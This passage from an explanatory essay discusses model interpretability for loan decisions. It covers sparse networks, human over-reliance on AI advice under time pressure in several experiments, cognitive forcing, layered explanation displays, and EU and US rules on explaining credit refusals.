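Gao and colleagues propose a way to apply the method to existing models. They train a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of one into that of the other, so that a mixture of layers from both can still predict text. The sparse network serves as a surrogate, so researchers have to test whether its circuits match those of the original.

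The follow-up found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks could be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary networks. It also counted the zeros as interpretable, which can inflate the total. If 99 weights in 100 are zero and people understand half of the rest, they can explain 99.5 per cent of all the weights but only half of the nonzero ones. A weight can also play different roles in different circuits.

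### What each reader can inspect

A person with little time cannot read through a library of 33,732 concepts. Madsen and colleagues answer that a reader needs only the concepts active in one output, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed per token. For longer passages, they add up each concept's contributions and rank the totals. At five seconds per concept, the bank's clerk would need 160 seconds to read all 32 named concepts, but she has 70. She could read the top 14, provided the bank also printed the totals for the other named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual.

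From this she could learn which concepts contributed to the word "refused", but not which facts in the application activated them. To find those facts, Steerling uses Integrated Gradients to score the input tokens. The method compares each token with a blank, which is more meaningful here than in most language models because Steerling filled in blanks throughout its training. As with SHAP values, though, an applicant can't reliably use the scores to predict what would happen if she paid off some of her debt. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

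The regulator needs to check more than the concepts in one output. At a minute per concept, she could check the named ones in about 14 weeks and the unnamed ones in another 42. Both together would take far less time than reading 30 million features found after training, which would take 250 working years. If she suspects discrimination, she can start with the 38 labels for demographic groups, which take 38 minutes. But even if none of them contributes to any refusal, the same information could have reached the decision through a leaky concept, an unnamed one or the residual.

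## Explaining a model to someone who must decide quickly

A loan officer who can overrule the model has a harder job than the clerk, who only checks that the computer applied it correctly. The officer has about two minutes to notice if the model is wrong about an applicant. Experiments suggest that being able to read the model doesn't always help her do this, and that it can make such mistakes harder to notice.

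### Apartment prices with a visible or a hidden formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated what New York apartments had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Most people also saw a price predicted by a linear model, which used either two of the facts or all eight. Some could see the model's formula, and for others it was hidden. The formula with two inputs was

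price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The researchers chose the apartments so that both versions of the model predicted the same rounded price for all but one. Differences in people's answers therefore came from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, people guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed the prediction best. The reported test statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups, so roughly four in five of them did better than the average person in those groups. But they followed the model no more closely than people given the eight-input version with its formula hidden. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model made better estimates than people without one, though they would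 have done better by copying its prediction.

The researchers also included two apartments that the model was bound to overprice. One, which they invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it at about $1.5 million because the formula adds $350,000 per bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People who could see a formula stayed about $37,000 (0.19 standard deviations) closer to this price than people who couldn't. In the second experiment, with all prices divided by ten, the gap was 0.34 standard deviations.

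The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input formula gave a price of $1.19 million. People with a model estimated the price less accurately than people without one, and those who could see a formula were the least accurate. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price. This is odd, because an estimate nearer the true price should usually be further from the model's.

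Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned half the participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table shows how many standard deviations closer people who saw the formula stayed to the model's inflated price than people who didn't.

| Apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms | No warning | Warning |
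|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 350 square feet | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The warning removed the difference for the first apartment and roughly halved it for the second, though the second reduction could be due to chance. It also moved people's estimates away from the inflated prices by about a third of a standard deviation overall.

In the third experiment, showing people the formula did no harm. They had estimated every price before they knew a model was involved, so they had already looked at each apartment without distraction.

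The visible formula with eight inputs did worst in the first two experiments. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers chose it after seeing the data. The figures are again in standard deviations.

| People with the visible eight-input formula, compared with the other three groups | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger error in guessing the model's prediction | 0.58 | 0.68 |
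| Further from the model's price on ordinary apartments | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Larger error in estimating the true price | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The participants weren't property experts, and all four experiments used linear models of apartment prices. A loan officer who applies the same decision tree every day might be less distracted by it. But the participants had no deadline for each apartment, so the harm didn't depend on haste. A bank that shows its officers a readable model should also warn them about unusual applications, such as those that resemble very few past loans.

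### What happens when the clock is running

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules, much as in the reading-speed experiments, but with a visible timer. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one the other 20 per cent. It gave a one-line reason, such as a symptom that the patient's other symptoms implied.

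In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Half saw a 60-second timer for each patient that turned red at zero, though they could continue after that. In the table, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point for accuracy.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy, no timer → timer | Seconds per patient | Over-reliance |
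|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Shown at the start | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after the person's own answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

With the timer, people who saw the recommendation at the start were much faster and only slightly less accurate, but they followed far more bad advice. Accuracy stayed high partly because the AI was usually right. Over-reliance rose by 18 percentage points, but only on the 40 per cent of recommendations that weren't the best, so the increase affected about seven patients in 100. A bank that measured only its officers' average accuracy could easily miss such a change.

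In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues tested the same people with and without a timer. They found no significant rise in over-reliance with the timer when the AI's advice came first. People who had worked with the timer kept up the faster pace after it was removed, so a rushed month might change how the bank's officers work in a later, quieter month.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, trained 47 people to predict whether a student would pass a class, then gave them an AI's prediction for each student and 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. People rejected 48 per cent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. A line fitted to the results for all four time limits gives an increase of about 15 percentage points between 10 and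 25 seconds, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 27.

The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer you see and adjust too little. Adjusting takes time, so a person in a hurry stops closer to the AI's answer.

A second experiment with 479 people tested whether it helps to spend more time on the cases where the AI is unsure. The last column covers the cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong.

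| Group | Seconds per case | Correct, all cases | Correct, AI unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time set at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and people saw whether it was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

People without the AI got 62 per cent of those difficult cases right. People shown its wrong answer got no more than 44 per cent right, even in the groups given the same 25 seconds. Extra time helped very little unless people also knew the AI was unsure, and no arrangement clearly improved accuracy over all cases. If the bank gives its officers more time when the forest's 500 trees are almost evenly split on an application, it should also tell them about the split.

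A deadline can make people less likely to follow a model's suggestion. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had for a first look from the time they had for a final decision after the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of a shorter first look depended on the task.

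Anchoring could also explain this result. Someone who has already given an answer starts from it and needs time to be persuaded out of it. A deadline may therefore keep people close to whichever answer came first, their own or the model's. The aliens experiment only partly fits this explanation, because over-reliance also rose a little when people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Evidence from medicine is thin. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants assessed tissue samples with an AI's help and made half of their 560 estimates under time pressure. Time pressure slightly raised their average reliance on the AI, from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 means ignoring its advice and 1 means matching it. Their confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5. These averages don't show whether the extra reliance made the estimates better or worse.

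### Making people think before they accept an answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with a simulated AI:

- People gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
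- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The AI identified this ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
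|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, the share of people who got the answer right despite a wrong suggestion more than tripled, an effect of 0.66 standard deviations. That share was still well below the share of people who got it right without an AI. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly.

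Forcing also made no significant difference to accuracy over all questions, so people must have lost elsewhere most of what they gained on the AI's mistakes. With a quarter of the suggestions wrong, the averages imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. People who have learned to doubt a model will sometimes reject it when it is right. Forcing is therefore most useful when following a wrong suggestion costs much more than rejecting a right one, as it does for a bank that loses far more on a bad loan than on a wrong refusal. (This applies when the model recommends approval. When it recommends refusal, the costs are the other way round.)

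Buçinca and colleagues did not measure response times, but the 30-second wait alone would take up a quarter of the loan officer's two minutes. When the timer was running in the experiment with aliens, asking for a person's own answer first took 14 seconds longer per patient than showing the recommendation at the start, and over-reliance was 15 points lower. Over 100 cases, that is 23 extra minutes to avoid following about six bad recommendations, or roughly four minutes each. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

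People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most from the forcing designs, and they were also the ones who trusted those designs less than the simple ones. Overall, participants tended to handle the AI's mistakes worst when using the designs they liked and trusted most.

The bank could reserve forcing, where staff answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, for the cases and people that need it. Swaroop and colleagues found that, under time pressure, answering first raised accuracy on hard questions from 55 to 70 per cent among the people who relied most on the AI. The others did about as well either way and were faster when they saw the recommendation at the start. This analysis was exploratory, so the bank would have to confirm the result with its own staff.

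### A display in layers

The loan officer sometimes needs only a short reason and sometimes needs to see how the model reached its answer. A layered display gives her the short reason first and lets her open more detail. Suppose the bank uses the large tree with 1,024 leaves, which asks ten questions about each applicant. For one refusal, the display might contain:

| Layer | What it shows | Time to read |
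|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Refuse: two missed payments this year, and repayments above half of income." | 5 seconds |
| Path | The ten questions, with this applicant's answers | 50 seconds |
| Whole model | All 1,023 questions | 85 minutes |

The times for the path and for the whole tree, which is meant for the auditor, use the earlier guess of five seconds per question. If the officer spends 50 seconds on the application and five on the reason, she has 65 seconds left. Reading the path would leave her 15, so she can't do it for every applicant and still have time to think.

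Some deadlines leave a person time for only the first layer of an explanation. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants had either 15 or 4 seconds for each scenario, and 4 seconds is too short for anyone to follow ten questions.

The first layer has to be true by itself, because many people will read nothing else. For a tree, the bank can give a minimal sufficient reason and, on the full path, grey out any conditions that the refusal didn't need. A warning about an unusual application belongs in the first layer too. In the apartment experiment, the warning helped people who had no reason to look for anything strange, and such people wouldn't open a second layer to find it.

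A forest's 500 paths are too many to show in a second layer, so the bank could instead show which single changes to the application would reverse the decision. The officer should know that these changes were found by testing the forest separately and don't show the steps behind its decision.

The experiments described here tested parts of such a display, but none tested all three layers together. The alien experiment used a one-line reason under a 60-second timer, but the reason and the recommendation always appeared together, so the reason's own effect is unknown. People in the study by Slack and colleagues followed paths through decision trees, but they had no deadline and were not deciding whether to overrule a model. The button tested by Buçinca and colleagues comes closest to opening a layer, but it hid both the AI's suggestion and the explanation until people clicked it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh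 and colleagues suggest hiding a model's formula until the user asks for it, but leave the idea for others to test.

The bank can run its own test by giving officers old applications with the real time limit and some deliberately wrong recommendations. One group sees only the recommendation, another also sees the one-line reason, and a third can open the path. The test needs about 170 answers to wrong recommendations per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 59 to 44 per cent. Twenty officers per group could provide these if each judged 36 applications, nine of them with wrong recommendations, so that three recommendations in four are still right. Twenty is a minimum, because nine answers from one person are less informative than nine from different people. The bank should also record how often officers open the path, because it can't help them if they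 rarely do.

### What the refused applicant must be told

The applicant has more time than the officer, but the law in Europe and the United States still favours short explanations. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor.

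The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

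Under this ruling, the bank couldn't satisfy an applicant by sending her the forest's 512,000 leaves, or even the 500 paths that her application took. The four lines of the small loan tree would probably be enough, with a note on which line applied to her. For the forest, the bank could write, "We would have approved your application if your repayments had been below 38 per cent of your income." It would have to find that figure by running the forest again.

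Having an officer make the final decision doesn't necessarily remove this duty. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An officer who has two minutes and follows nearly every recommendation may therefore make little legal difference.

American law instead entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the principal reasons. Under Regulation B as it stood in 2025, a lender could either state them in the refusal or tell the applicant that she could ask for them. Saying that she had failed to reach the required score was not enough. The official commentary set no fixed number of reasons but advised that more than four were unlikely to help. It also said that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. A notice could therefore list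 "length of employment" without saying how many years would have been enough.

A bank that works in both places could use one letter with up to four accurate reasons and, for each, the change that would have reversed the decision, if there is one. If no single change would have been enough, the bank should say so, because an applicant who reads "high debt" may otherwise spend a year paying off a loan and be refused again. Both sets of rules can change, so the bank should check the current texts before settling on the wording.
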